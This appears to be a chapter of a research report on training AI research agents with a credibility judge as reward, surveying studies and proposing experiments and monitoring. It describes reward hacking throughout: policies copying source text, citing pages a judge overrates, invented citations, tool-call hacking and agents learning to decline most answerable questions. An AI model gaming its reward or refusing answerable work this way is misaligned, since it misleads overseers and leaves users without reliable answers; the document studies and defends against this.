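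## What training runs have shown about the use of sources

Nobody appears to have published a training run that rewarded an agent for citing pages a credibility judge rated highly, with an independent check of whether the pages it cited became more reliable. Such a test would provide the best evidence on the judge.

A few rewards come close to rating the credibility of cited pages. The reward for Kondapalli and colleagues' router includes a trust score, but the router doesn't choose pages. *ATTRICITE* (2026) uses GRPO to train a small model to find the paper a published author cited in a given passage, so the reward depends on the author's choice rather than on a rating. The "source-consistency" reward in *SOAR* (2026) compares an agent's evidence with the source the agent declares, regardless of its quality.

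Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that searched the web and quoted pages, partly on people's preferences between pairs of answers. They warned that a sufficiently capable model would cherry-pick sources likely to convince people, even if those sources didn't fairly represent the evidence. If a language model judged credibility instead, the policy would learn to cherry-pick sources that the judge rates highly.

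Runs with other rewards offer indirect evidence. Most of them don't show how well a policy finds sources, because the developers gave it the documents.

### Agents that stop at the first answer

Yang, Zeng and Li (2026), in *EchoSpec*, studied agents that write their own searches. The agents answered questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, using a collection of 21 million passages. They could run up to four searches, each returning three passages. The team then added "echoes", paraphrased copies of a short false claim with no evidence behind it, while keeping the passage with the true answer in the collection.

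One echo changed between 29% and 48% of a model's correct answers to the false answer, and eight echoes changed between 58% and 66%. Search-R1, an agent whose training rewarded only correct answers, switched slightly more often than the model it started from (66% against 61% with eight echoes). The table shows what happened when the team trained a similar agent themselves.

| Measure | Qwen2.5-7B | After training on correct answers |
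|---|---|---|
| Found the true passage, one echo | 52.6% | 72.0% |
| Found the true passage, eight echoes | 20.1% | 31.2% |
| Switched to the false answer after finding the passage, eight echoes | 30.8% | 33.7% |
| Switched without finding the passage, eight echoes | 69.7% | 81.9% |

Training made the agent better at finding the true passage, but also more likely to accept the echoes' answer when it didn't find that passage. With eight echoes, it usually didn't find it, because the echoes filled the top search results and the agent stopped searching. Search-R1 averaged 2.49 searches per question on the clean collection, 1.89 with eight false echoes and 1.91 with eight true ones, so it stopped because it had seen an answer, whether or not that answer was true.

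Yang and colleagues then changed the reward so that a correct answer earned full marks only if the agent had retrieved the true passage, a wrong answer lost points, and declining to answer carried no penalty. The agent also got a bonus for retrieving the true passage and a smaller one for retrieving the articles leading to it, whatever it answered. Before training with this reward, the team fine-tuned the model on example searches that continued past the echoes. The resulting 7-billion-parameter agent switched in only 29% to 31% of cases with eight echoes, at least 30 percentage points below each of seven existing agents. It still found the true passage for only about 27% of questions, so some of the improvement probably comes from declining to answer.

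This is the best evidence that training can change what an agent looks for, as well as how it uses the pages it gets. But the training code had a record of which passage was right, and a credibility judge has to work that out without one.

The same study also shows that, in practice, a penalty with a small weight can still distort training. When the penalty for a wrong answer was only 0.1, the model trained using GRPO with its usual division by the standard deviation learned to decline 61% to 79% of answerable questions within 50 steps.

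### Reliability labels in the prompt

A developer might also show reliability ratings to the policy, next to each search result. Su, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, tested how models use such labels. Their test, TRUSTSWAP, has 1,584 claims, each with a few pieces of evidence whose sources carry a label such as HIGH or LOW trust. The model decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient. It also outputs its confidence and whether to seek more evidence. The researchers then swap the HIGH and LOW labels, leave the texts and source names unchanged, and ask again.

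One proposal is that credibility labels should affect the model's confidence and its requests for more evidence, while the verdict should follow the texts. Confidence and requests each moved in the intended direction in 49 of 50 comparisons, but verdicts also changed. In one case, two pages from ice.gov gave figures for how many gang members the US immigration agency had removed. A trained model was 95% confident that the pages supported the claim of "thousands". When both labels changed to LOW, it answered that the evidence wasn't enough.

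Swapping the labels changed 4% to 23% of confident verdicts in Qwen3 models across three datasets and two prompts. It changed 16% to 50% of those in Veri-R1, an existing fact-checking model trained by reinforcement learning, though Veri-R1 had to answer in an unfamiliar format. The next table shows the main setting, which used real-world claims and a prompt that explained the labels without giving advice.

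| Measure | Untrained | After GRPO | After GRPO with swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B model: verdicts changed | 7.6% | 8.9% | 7.8% |
| 8B model: verdicts changed | 10.5% | 15.0% | 14.7% |
| 8B model: changed between "supports" and "refutes" | 4.2% | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| 8B model: changed to or from "not enough evidence" | 6.3% | 12.5% | 11.7% |
| 8B model: all answers of "not enough evidence" | 16.0% | 26.0% | 24.7% |

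The training reward covered format, correct verdicts and citations of evidence, but not trust. Even so, GRPO made the 8-billion-parameter model more sensitive to the labels in all six settings.

The whole increase in the main setting comes from changes to or from "not enough evidence", so how bad it is depends on how one views abstaining. A careful person might also abstain after learning that every source is unreliable. Outright reversals are harder to defend, but they became rarer. The trained model also answered "not enough evidence" more often overall, so some of the increase may reflect a greater tendency to abstain rather than a stronger response to labels.

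The training data was also flawed because every claim with a low-trust source was false, so the model could earn reward by treating a LOW label as a sign of falsehood. Learning to do this should have produced more switches to "refutes", but reversals fell, so the flaw doesn't obviously explain the result. Only a run on data without the flaw could rule out that explanation.

As a remedy, the researchers trained the model on each claim twice, once with the original labels and once with swapped ones, and rewarded it for giving the same verdict both times. At 4 billion parameters, this reduced label-driven changes by 7% to 35% in four of six settings, without lowering accuracy. It also helped on claims without labels, which the model had never seen in training, but it didn't reduce reversals. At 8 billion parameters the effect was too small to detect, perhaps because those runs used a quarter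 of the learning rate for the same 25 steps.

Two other attempts are more discouraging for reward designers. Su and colleagues added reward terms for matching the model's confidence and search requests to how trustworthy its sources were, but verdicts in the main setting changed about as often as before. A prompt that stated the rule about labels made verdict changes more frequent in 14 of 15 cases, mostly because it also included advice to ask for more evidence when all the sources were weak.

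A research agent that can see credibility ratings may rely on them instead of reading the pages. If it sees that the magnesium blog has a high rating, it may accept the blog's claim about insomnia with less checking. The experiment can't show whether the model would also search for highly rated pages, because the evidence was fixed and the model's requests for more were never carried out.

### Rewarding independent sources

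The run closest to the missing experiment is by Zhao and colleagues. Their six-layer decision tree checks how an answer uses its sources and labels it with the number of the first layer it fails, or 7 if it passes them all. They first applied the tree to 256 answers from Tencent's search assistant Yuanbao, all of which had passed an automatic check for correctness. In 33.2% of them, several citations that would look independent to a reader led back to the same origin, such as a press release that different sites had reprinted.

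A 4-billion-parameter model, trained to apply the tree, then supplied the only reward for an 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward was (label − 1)/6, so a full pass, labeled 7, earned 1. After 200 steps, the policy's mean label on 512 questions had risen from 2.83 to 4.19, as scored by Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had supplied no reward.

| Label | First failure | Yuanbao | Policy before | Policy after |
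|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A core claim has no valid, relevant citation | 9.0% | 36.3% | 3.9% |
| 2 | Only one source supports it | 1.6% | 8.2% | 0.8% |
| 3 | The sources share one origin | 33.2% | 24.0% | 33.6% |
| 4 | The answer misses a conflict between sources | 12.5% | 12.3% | 21.5% |
| 5 | It distorts what the sources agree on, or doesn't attribute each side of a conflict | 9.8% | 10.4% | 24.0% |
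| 6 | It weighs the sources badly | 0.8% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| 7 | None | 33.2% | 4.9% | 9.8% |

By a rough split, about two thirds of the improvement came from the policy learning to attach valid citations at all. Before training, over a third of its answers failed at the first layer of the tree, which checks for valid citations, and afterwards hardly any did. Among answers that passed that layer, the mean label rose only from 3.9 to 4.3.

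Among answers that reached the check for whether all their sources had one origin, the failure rate fell from 43% before training to 35% afterwards. The share of all answers that failed this check rose from 24.0% to 33.6%, because far more answers reached it after training.

The retrieved documents limit how high a label an honest answer can get. If they all go back to one press release, a truthful answer can't get a label above 3. Zhao and colleagues call this limit the honest ceiling. They planned to sort the test questions by ceiling and look for answers labelled above it, because such answers mean either that the judge has made a mistake or that the policy has learned to pass off copies as independent sources. They give no results for this check, which would have been the study's most direct test of reward hacking.

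Gemini's scores are a partial substitute. A second model can catch the reward model's mistakes, but Gemini applied the same six layers, so its scores would reflect any flaw in those criteria. Neither model checked whether the answers were true, and the team doesn't claim that the answers became more accurate.

The experiment also can't show which pages a policy would seek, because the researchers froze the search results and trained the policy only to write the final answer. Each document came labeled with its authority level, so the judge didn't have to work out which sources were reliable. A policy that could search might learn to find independent confirmation, but it might equally learn to find sites that disguise where their text came from. The judge would give both the same label if it couldn't trace the text's origin.

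### How citation rewards go wrong

#### Copying

A reward for supported sentences has an easy solution, which is to copy them. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, the sentences that Qwen3.5-9B wrote itself were unsupported 3.7 times as often as those it copied from the supplied passages. The expected reward is therefore

reward = *s*<sub>own</sub> + *ρ*(*s*<sub>copied</sub> − *s*<sub>own</sub>),

where *ρ* is the share of copied sentences and each *s* is the share of that kind of sentence that a checker accepts. Because *s*<sub>copied</sub> is larger, the model can raise its reward by increasing *ρ* without getting any better at writing supported sentences.

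The trained model copied from its sources, and the usual defences against copying produced new problems. One defence penalises the model for moving away from its starting behaviour, and the other penalises copying directly.

| Training | Sentences supported | Words copied | Words per answer | Questions declined | Exact-match score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 6.1% | 45.5 |
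| GRPO | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 0.0% | 27.6 |
| GRPO, penalty for moving away | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 14.7% | 41.8 |
| GRPO, penalty for copying | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 64.5% | 20.2 |

All three trained models earned higher rewards than the untrained one but gave fewer correct answers. The model trained with the copying penalty declined most questions and filled many of its answers with sentences like "The song was released", which a checker accepts based on the question alone.

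Judging each sentence separately helped. GRPO gives every sentence in an answer the same advantage, so among the sentences it pushed up or down, it pushed up copied ones almost as often (72.0%) as supported, original ones (75.5%). The study's own method compares each sentence's score with the scores of all other sentences sampled for the same question, so copied and empty sentences rank last. For the median combination of model and dataset, this cut the error rate of the model's own sentences by 38% and increased the number of supported ones by 46%.

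A credibility reward for a whole report has the same weakness. If one of a report's twenty citations is to a trade group's sales page and the report scores highest in its group, training reinforces that citation along with the other nineteen. Copying could also lead a policy to prefer pages that state their conclusion in one confident sentence, because they are easier to copy from than pages that spread it over several careful paragraphs. Nobody has tested this, since the passages in these runs were fixed.

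#### Narrow tool use

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, describe a failure they call tool-call hacking, in which an agent earns its reward without its search results affecting its reasoning. They trained agents with several tools, including web search and a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between entities. When the reward covered only format and correct answers, the agents concentrated their calls on fewer and fewer tools.

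That pattern alone is weak evidence of hacking, because the training questions came from two datasets built on Wikipedia and one tool may have been the best for them. Better evidence is that adding an irrelevant tool lowered the agent's score on a set of biomedical questions from 38.9 to 31.8.

The paper's alternative rewards the agent for using what it finds. After each search, the agent must say whether the results were helpful and cite the ones it used. The training code then sometimes replaces the cited text with something off topic. If the agent relied on the text, it should now be less inclined to call the results helpful, and the reward measures that change. With the irrelevant tool, the score of the agent trained this way fell only from 45.6 to 43.9.

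One part of this reward would be risky for source quality. When the agent has called its results unhelpful, the code replaces one with a relevant-sounding snippet written by a language model, and the snippet may be false. The agent gets a higher reward if it then becomes more inclined to call the results helpful. This teaches it to respond to relevance, but may also teach it to accept any plausible text.

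The equivalent for pages would be a policy that settles on a handful of sites, which could be good or bad depending on the sites. Ma and colleagues tracked which tools the agent used but not which publishers it relied on, so their results don't show how quickly this might happen.

#### Invented citations

A model can also make up its sources. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) registered his predictions, then asked 12 open models without a search tool 900 questions about case law, science and medicine. Some were base models, trained only to predict text, and others came from later stages of training. On questions about obscure but real publications, the estimated share of answers with an invented citation rose from 5% for base models to 57% for fully trained ones.

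He reasoned that if rewards had caused the rise, it would be steepest on the obscure questions, where inventing a source would help a model most. It wasn't, either with the original 12 models or after he added three more. Most of the rise had also happened by the end of supervised fine-tuning, in which models imitate example answers and receive no reward. Base models rarely cite anything. One gave citations in 5% of its answers and its final version in 76%, so the final version had many more chances to invent a source.

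Changing the prompt had a clearer effect. When Naboulsi asked for at least two academic citations, the share of the trained models' answers that contained invented citations rose from 34% to 74%. When the prompt asked for a longer answer without mentioning sources, the share was only about 45%. With the extra models included, asking for citations still raised the share by about 40 points. But a model that simply follows instructions would also supply two citations when told to, whether or not it knew any.

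Naboulsi also trained a simple preference model on surface features of citations, such as their number and format, without checking whether the sources existed. It scored the fully trained version of the language model above the base version in 86% of pairs, mainly because the fully trained version cited more. Such a judge would reward invented sources. He concludes that fake citations are "possibly, but not proven" a form of reward hacking, and that proof would require changing the reward during training.

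DR Tulu's ID check would catch an invented source but would not remove the pressure to cite something. A reward that gives 0 to every uncited claim resembles the prompt that demands two citations, and a policy with no good source for a claim could cite a real but poor page to avoid the 0. This is a guess, because the models given that prompt answered from memory and had no pages to choose from.

### The experiment that would settle it

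A direct test needs a policy that controls its own searches. It also needs at least three versions of the same run, with the same starting model and questions:

1. The ordinary reward, with no credibility term.
2. The same reward plus the judge's page ratings.
3. The same reward plus shuffled ratings, where each page keeps one rating that belongs to some other page.

The shuffled version matters because any extra term changes how GRPO ranks the rollouts. If versions 2 and 3 both cite fewer pages than version 1, for example, the content of the ratings isn't the reason for the drop.

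It would be cheapest to start with an artificial web. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) generates small internets and assigns every site a credibility score, from 0.1 to 0.4 for poor sites and 0.6 to 0.9 for good ones. A fourth version of the run could use these true scores as its reward, which would show how much a perfect judge could achieve. The generator would need to include middling sites, which are common in real search results but which the paper's main tests left out because models struggled to tell them apart from the others. It should also vary a page's style independently of its reliability, as in the documents that Rousseau and colleagues generated, so that a policy can't identify good sites by their appearance.

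The real web is the harder and more important test. All versions should search the same stored copy of it, so that changes to the pages don't affect the comparison. People who don't know which version cited a page, or how the judge rated it, would then research the publisher and the claim.

If 70% of cited pages were reliable without the credibility term and 80% with it, researchers would need about 290 labelled pages per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, assuming the pages were independent. But pages cited for the same question tend to be alike. With five pages per question and a correlation of 0.2 between them, the number needed grows by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8, to about 530. Labelling them would take roughly 180 person-hours per version if two people each spent ten minutes on every page. Each version also needs several training runs, since two runs of the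 same recipe can produce different results.

Looking up existing ratings of websites takes less compute than rating pages with a language model, but it can reward a policy for citing fewer credible sites. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* uses ratings for about 8,000 sites and leaves unrated ones out of its scores. With this method, a report that cites six credible sites, two poor ones and two unrated ones would score 6/8, or 75%. If training led the policy to cite three credible sites and seven unrated blogs instead, the score would rise to 100%.

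The result can also depend on the choice of ratings. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) compared the sources of Google's AI summaries with ordinary first-page results. The summaries' sources were more credible under the study's main measure and two alternatives based on ratings. A third alternative, based on a graph of websites, showed a small difference in the other direction that could easily be due to chance. Researchers should therefore choose their measures before training and report the results for all of them.

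A policy can raise its share of reliable pages by citing less, so the researchers also need to count the claims in each report, how many of them are correct and how many have no citation. They should also record the share of reliable pages among the search results, the pages the policy opens and the pages it cites. If the share rises only among the cited pages, the policy has learned to pick better from the same results. If it rises in the search results too, the policy has learned to write better queries.

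It would be worrying if the judge's average rating went up while the human labels stayed the same or got worse. The policy would then have learned to find pages that the judge rates highly rather than more reliable ones, as Nakano and colleagues feared. The researchers could predict which pages those would be by measuring the exposure of each type of unreliable page before training, then check whether the policy starts citing the types with the highest exposure first.

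## Watching the training run and correcting the reward

A credibility judge can pass every test before training and still fail during it, because the policy keeps changing which pages the judge rates. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) recorded this kind of failure in *Rubric Dropout*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, graded the same answers to a separate set of questions. Both scores rose until about step 240. Sonnet's score then fell from its peak of 31% while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%, so the training judge's scores alone would have suggested steady progress.

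The training runs in this section, including that study's, rewarded answers to medical, scientific or general questions, and none used page ratings in the reward.

### What to log

The developer needs a fixed set of a few hundred questions that the policy never trains on, and should record every measure below before and during training.

| Measure | How often | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Training judge's mean page rating | Every step | Whether the policy is raising this part of the reward |
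| Held-out judge's mean rating of the same pages | Every 20 to 25 steps | Gains that only the training judge sees |
| Human ratings of newly cited pages | Every 100 steps | Whether the new pages are reliable |
| Number of domains cited, and their shares | Every 20 to 25 steps | A policy settling on a few sites |
| Citations per claim, and claims that lack a citation they need | Every 20 to 25 steps | Citations dropped to avoid low ratings |
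| Accuracy on questions with known answers | Every 100 steps | Whether the sources lead to better answers |

The held-out judge scores pages only for monitoring, not for reward. It should come from a different model family and research each page without the training judge's rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues found that even after training with their stronger judge, models grading by the rubric preferred the trained policy's answers, while models judging overall quality without it preferred the original policy's. The trained policy's answers had become more complete but less accurate and less concise. Similarly, if a credibility rubric omits who funds a site, a second judge using that rubric will miss the same lobbying pages as the first.

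An expensive held-out judge can rate just a sample of the pages. In the earlier cost example, the training judge makes 5,120 ratings per training step, or 128,000 in 25 steps. If the held-out judge costs 20 times as much per page, having it rate a sample of 1,000 pages adds about 16% to the cost of rating.

People should rate the pages that the policy cites for a question now but didn't cite at the previous checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues similarly counted only newly gained credit. If a fifth of citations are new and their reliability falls from 90% to 80%, the reliability of all citations falls by only two points, which is very hard to detect. Some citations also change by chance, so the developer can get a fair baseline by running the starting policy twice and having people rate the pages that appear only in the second run.

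The effective number of domains is a useful summary. It is 1 divided by the sum of the squared citation shares. Ten domains with 10% of citations each give an effective number of 10. If one domain has 50% and ten others have 5% each, the effective number is only 3.6, although the policy cites eleven domains.

None of these measures shows which good sources are missing. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) tested an Icelandic service that answers questions about the European Union. In 287 answers based on web search, the service never cited RÚV, the public broadcaster and the country's most widely used news source. To catch such gaps, a developer can list sources that a good report on certain questions would draw on, including some that disagree with the majority, and track how often the policy cites them.

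The set-up has to stay fixed, though. When Einarsson and colleagues reran the questions with the same model and a nearly identical prompt, but collected the citations in a structured format, RÚV received 50 citations both with and without a list of trusted sites in the prompt. A source can therefore disappear or reappear for reasons unrelated to training.

Answer quality is a poor substitute for checking sources. In the Icelandic study, reviewers flagged some web answers as having an untrustworthy or irrelevant source, but these answers were not significantly worse at addressing the question, reading well or avoiding invented facts. The questions with known answers should include some where many websites repeat the wrong answer, because the choice of source matters most for those questions.

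Keeping the full rollouts lets developers look for patterns they hadn't planned to measure. Wang and colleagues built an agent that reads training logs and compares early answers with late ones to find when reward hacking began. It detected the hacking in all six of their runs where a policy had exploited a planted bias, and it estimated the starting step with an average error of 20 steps. Simpler monitors with a fixed procedure missed three of the six. Because all six runs contained hacking, the comparison doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

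Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that can be measured without a second judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled ten answers per question, and measured how much less likely the policy was to write those answers without the rubric. The gap narrowed as the policy improved, and in all four runs it was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the reference judges' score peaked. A developer could try the same measurement with instructions about source quality, but nobody has checked whether it works when the policy is choosing pages.

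### What testers noticed at Anthropic

The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* describes Anthropic's Research feature for Claude, in which a lead agent plans the work and several others search in parallel. In a June 2025 account, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, Anthropic reported that human testers noticed early versions regularly picking content farms over better sources that ranked lower in the search results, including academic papers and some personal blogs. Anthropic added guidance on source quality to the prompts, which helped fix this.

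Anthropic also used a language model judge to score outputs on five criteria, including source quality, according to *multi agent research system*, a summary of the same account. The summary lists the preference for content farms among the problems that automated evaluation missed.

This work involved prompting and evaluation, not training on page ratings. Anthropic gave no figures for how common the problem was or how much the guidance helped, and didn't report how the judge had scored the content farms. The example of personal blogs is still a useful warning, because *DREAM*'s scale puts unverified blogs below general commercial sites, so a judge using it could easily have preferred the content farms too.

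### Signs of failure

Each of the signs below also has an innocent explanation, so it is a reason to investigate before changing the reward.

| Sign | Likely cause | Innocent explanation | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge's rating rises while human ratings stay flat | The policy is finding pages that the judge overrates | Nearly all the pages were already reliable, or the human sample is too small | Have people research the new pages with the highest ratings |
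| Citations narrow to fewer domains | The policy has learned that a few sites always score well | A few sites really are the best for these questions, as with drug doses | See whether good pages from other sites were in the search results |
| Contrary or specialist sources vanish | The judge marks down little-known publishers or claims that few other sites repeat | The sources were wrong, or the search tool stopped returning them | Have the judge rate the vanished pages, and repeat the old searches |
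| Citations per claim fall | Dropping a weak citation is easier than replacing it | The policy has stopped citing several copies of the same source | Count the claims that need a citation and have none |
| One type of page grows | The judge often accepts this type and the policy often finds it | The type suits the questions, as clinical guidelines suit medical ones | Measure the judge's false acceptance rate for that type |

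The example rubric could itself cause the third sign. Its scores depend on whether independent sources agree with the claim, so a specialist who is right before everyone else would lose credit.

If the cause is still unclear, the developer can return to the last checkpoint before the warning sign appeared and train from it twice for about 100 steps, once with the credibility term and once without. If the sign appears in both runs, the term probably isn't responsible.

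### A worked example

The numbers in this table are invented. At each checkpoint, people rate 200 newly cited pages, each from a different question.

| Measure | Start | Step 200 | Step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training judge's mean rating | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Held-out judge's mean rating | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Newly cited pages that people rate reliable | 180 (90%) | 178 (89%) | 160 (80%) |
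| Effective number of domains | 140 | 125 | 90 |
| Citations per claim | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Trade-group pages, as a share of citations | 2% | 3% | 9% |
| Accuracy on known answers | 71% | 74% | 74% |

The results at step 200 give little reason to worry. The human ratings are flat, but they started at 90%, and both judges' ratings have risen. By step 400, the training judge's rating has risen by another 0.09 and the held-out judge's by only 0.01, while the share of reliable pages has dropped by ten points (95% confidence interval about 3 to 17 points). Accuracy hasn't changed, so monitoring it alone would have missed the problem.

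The developer then sorts the 40 unreliable pages by type and finds that 22 come from trade groups. Next, the developer tests the judge on trade-group pages and checks whether its rubric includes a question about who benefits from the claim.

The sample size of 200 comes from the standard formula for comparing two shares, with a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the change:

*n* = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.85 × 0.15) + 0.84 × √(0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2)]² / (0.9 − 0.8)² ≈ 199 pages per checkpoint.

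With only 50 pages per checkpoint, the developer would miss the same drop about 70% of the time. The developer would also need more pages if several came from the same question.

If two people spend ten minutes each on every page, rating 200 pages takes about 67 hours. A larger baseline reduces the number of pages needed at each later checkpoint, to about 110 if 600 are rated at the start. Repeated checks also produce false alarms. Even if nothing is wrong, a run with ten checks has up to about a one in five chance of showing at least one apparent drop, so a developer should confirm a drop with a fresh sample before acting on it.

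### Corrections and their costs

Nobody has tested any of the following corrections on a reward that includes a judge's page ratings. For domain ratings and curated collections, there is at least evidence about source quality, but it comes from evaluations of finished systems.

| Correction | Closest evidence | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the rubric | Training on general questions | A few rounds of model calls, plus new tests |
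| Drop criteria at random | Training on medical and science questions | Almost none |
| Use several judges | Training on medical and science questions | One more set of ratings per judge |
| Veto only clearly bad pages | None | Almost none |
| Add domain ratings | Evaluations of cited sites | Access to ratings, which cover only some sites |
| Use a curated collection | People's reviews of a finished system's sources | Building and updating the collection |
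| Drop the term | Training with and without a citation-support term | None, and it saves the cost of judging |

#### Repairing the rubric

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for weaknesses in a rubric before training starts. One model writes a response that gets full marks but has a serious defect, and another confirms the defect. A third then revises the rubric. The revision is accepted only if the bad response loses marks and a reviewing model approves it. This continues for up to seven rounds.

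On nine sets of paired answers, the repaired rubrics picked the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the originals. When the attacking model described possible defects without writing a response, accuracy was only 71.7%. Training three small policies with the repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, though often only slightly ahead of the next-best method.

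In a credibility reward, the unreliable pages that human raters find can serve as ready-made attacks. Repairing the rubric should also take less work than in *Rubric Armor*, which repairs a separate rubric for every question, because one credibility rubric can cover all pages. But people should confirm the defects, since a model checking for them may be fooled by the same lobbying site as the judge.

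A repaired rubric needs a new test with many unreliable pages. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) revised a judge's rubric to fit the known outcomes of customer-service tasks. The false acceptance rate fell from 17.3% to 11.5%, but the entire drop came from three cases, and overall agreement didn't improve significantly. The developer must also delete stored ratings after a repair, or pages will keep their scores from the old rubric.

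#### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* leaves out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so the policy can't rely on any one of them. All rollouts for the same question are scored on the same criteria, which keeps their scores comparable. The judge still evaluates the full rubric in one call, so the method adds no judging compute.

Dropping half the criteria raised Sonnet's average score for the 8-billion-parameter model over steps 400 to 600, from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical questions and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions. At a 60% dropout rate, the medical score was slightly worse than with no dropout. The peak scores hardly differed, so the method mainly slows the later decline. The science score still fell 16 points from its peak with dropout, compared with 21.5 points without it. Stopping at the peak would have helped more, but finding the peak requires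 a second judge.

A version that drops similar criteria together did even better. This version would suit *SourceBench*, whose author, ownership and domain scores overlap. The specimen rubric should always keep the rule that gives contradicted claims a 0. Dropping the question about financial stakes is also risky, because a seller's page could get full marks on every step that leaves the question out.

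#### Several judges

*Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) compared policies trained with one judge and with two. Averaging the scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1 produced a policy that scored 0.307 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark. Policies trained with just one of these judges scored 0.296 and 0.338. Excluding the roughly 5% of answers on which the judges disagreed most raised the two-judge score to 0.347. The best set-up paired DeepSeek with GPT-4o-mini, gave more weight to the more confident judge and excluded answers on which the two disagreed. It scored 0.364, compared with 0.339 for the best single judge.

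These gains are less certain than they appear. Without the confidence weights, the second pair scored 0.295 even with disagreements excluded, which is worse than either judge alone. In a smaller test with the first pair, excluding 2% of answers gave 0.273, compared with 0.314 when none were excluded. Excluding so few answers seems unlikely to do that much harm, so chance differences between training runs probably explain much of these results. On science questions, the improvement was not statistically significant.

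Excluding rollouts on which the judges disagree could also weaken a credibility reward. If only one of the two judges recognises a lobbying site, the rollout has no effect on training, so the policy becomes no less likely to cite the site again. Using the lower of the two ratings would penalise the citation.

#### A veto instead of a rating

Suppose the judge gives a health agency's page 0.85 and the redesigned magnesium blog 0.9. With graded ratings, the rollout that cites the blog gets the higher reward. If the judge only rejects clearly bad pages and every other page gets 1, the two rollouts tie on credibility, and the rest of the reward determines which scores higher. The policy then gets no extra reward for finding the pages that the judge overrates most.

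The drawback is that a mediocre page also gets the same score as an excellent one. Questions with few good sources remain a problem, because a lone rollout citing a sales page that passes the veto still gets a large advantage. A claim that cites a rejected page should score slightly more than one with no citation, perhaps 0.1 against 0, so that hiding a bad source never raises the score.

No published run has tested such a veto. The closest is the training of Alibaba's medical assistant, which lost reward for citing anything outside a prepared list. That rule is much stricter than a veto, and the assistant's citation gains were unstable.

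#### Domain ratings and curated collections

The Icelandic study shows why a site's rating is useful but not sufficient. Reviewers flagged more than half of the citations to one tabloid-style site, but only 10% of those to a trusted site that tracks the referendum debate. They also flagged eight pages from Vísir, a mainstream news portal. Every Vísir page they called untrustworthy was an opinion piece by a member of the public, which the portal keeps separate from its news. A single rating for the whole site would treat both kinds of page alike. A sensible use of domain ratings is to check a page more thoroughly when it has a high rating but its site is poorly rated or unrated.

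Asking the model to prefer certain sites has a limited effect. Listing trusted sites in the prompt raised their share of citations from 12% to 21%. Sites outside the list aren't necessarily bad, but the result suggests that prompt guidance won't always replace the credibility term, even though it helped Anthropic.

Einarsson and colleagues also compared web search with a collection of about 670 vetted articles, most of them more than a decade old. Reviewers flagged at least one source in 35% of web answers and 6% of answers from the collection, but the rates aren't comparable because reviewers could flag the collection's articles only as outdated. Answers addressed the question 91.5% of the time with web search and 48.5% with the collection. When answers from the collection didn't address the question, it was usually because the collection lacked the material, and the response stated that.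 Among answers that addressed the question, reviewers considered 87% from the collection and 72% from the web publishable with minor edits.

A curated collection therefore suits a narrow subject if its owner can keep it up to date, but it would leave too many questions unanswered for a general research agent.

#### Dropping the term

The easiest correction is to remove the credibility term, and no published run shows that removing it does any harm. DR Tulu did about as well overall without its citation term, though that term measured whether cited pages supported the claims, not whether the pages were credible. The developer should also go back to a checkpoint from before the decline, because removing a reward doesn't undo what the policy has already learned.

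### When to keep, weaken or remove the term

The credibility term is worth keeping if people rate the newly cited pages as more reliable than those from a branch trained without it, and coverage and accuracy don't fall. If the ratings are the same, the term isn't worth keeping, because the judge costs money and gives the policy something to exploit. Rating about 200 pages from each branch would usually be enough to detect an increase from 80% to 90% in the share of pages rated reliable.

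If the judge overrates one recognisable type of page but still catches clearly bad ones, the developer should use the credibility term only to veto clearly bad pages while repairing the rubric. Lowering the term's weight is a poor substitute, because under GRPO even a small weight gives little protection against the overrating when rollouts are otherwise about equal. The developer can restore the graded rating once the judge with the repaired rubric passes a test on new pages of that type.

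Developers should remove the credibility term from the reward if a fresh human sample confirms a drop in source reliability that doesn't appear in the branch trained without the term, and the bad pages share no type that a repair could target. They should also remove it if a repaired judge fails again in the same run. A developer who can't pay for human ratings during training should leave the term out from the start, because without those ratings, a rising score from the judge could mean either better sources or bad sources that look more credible.
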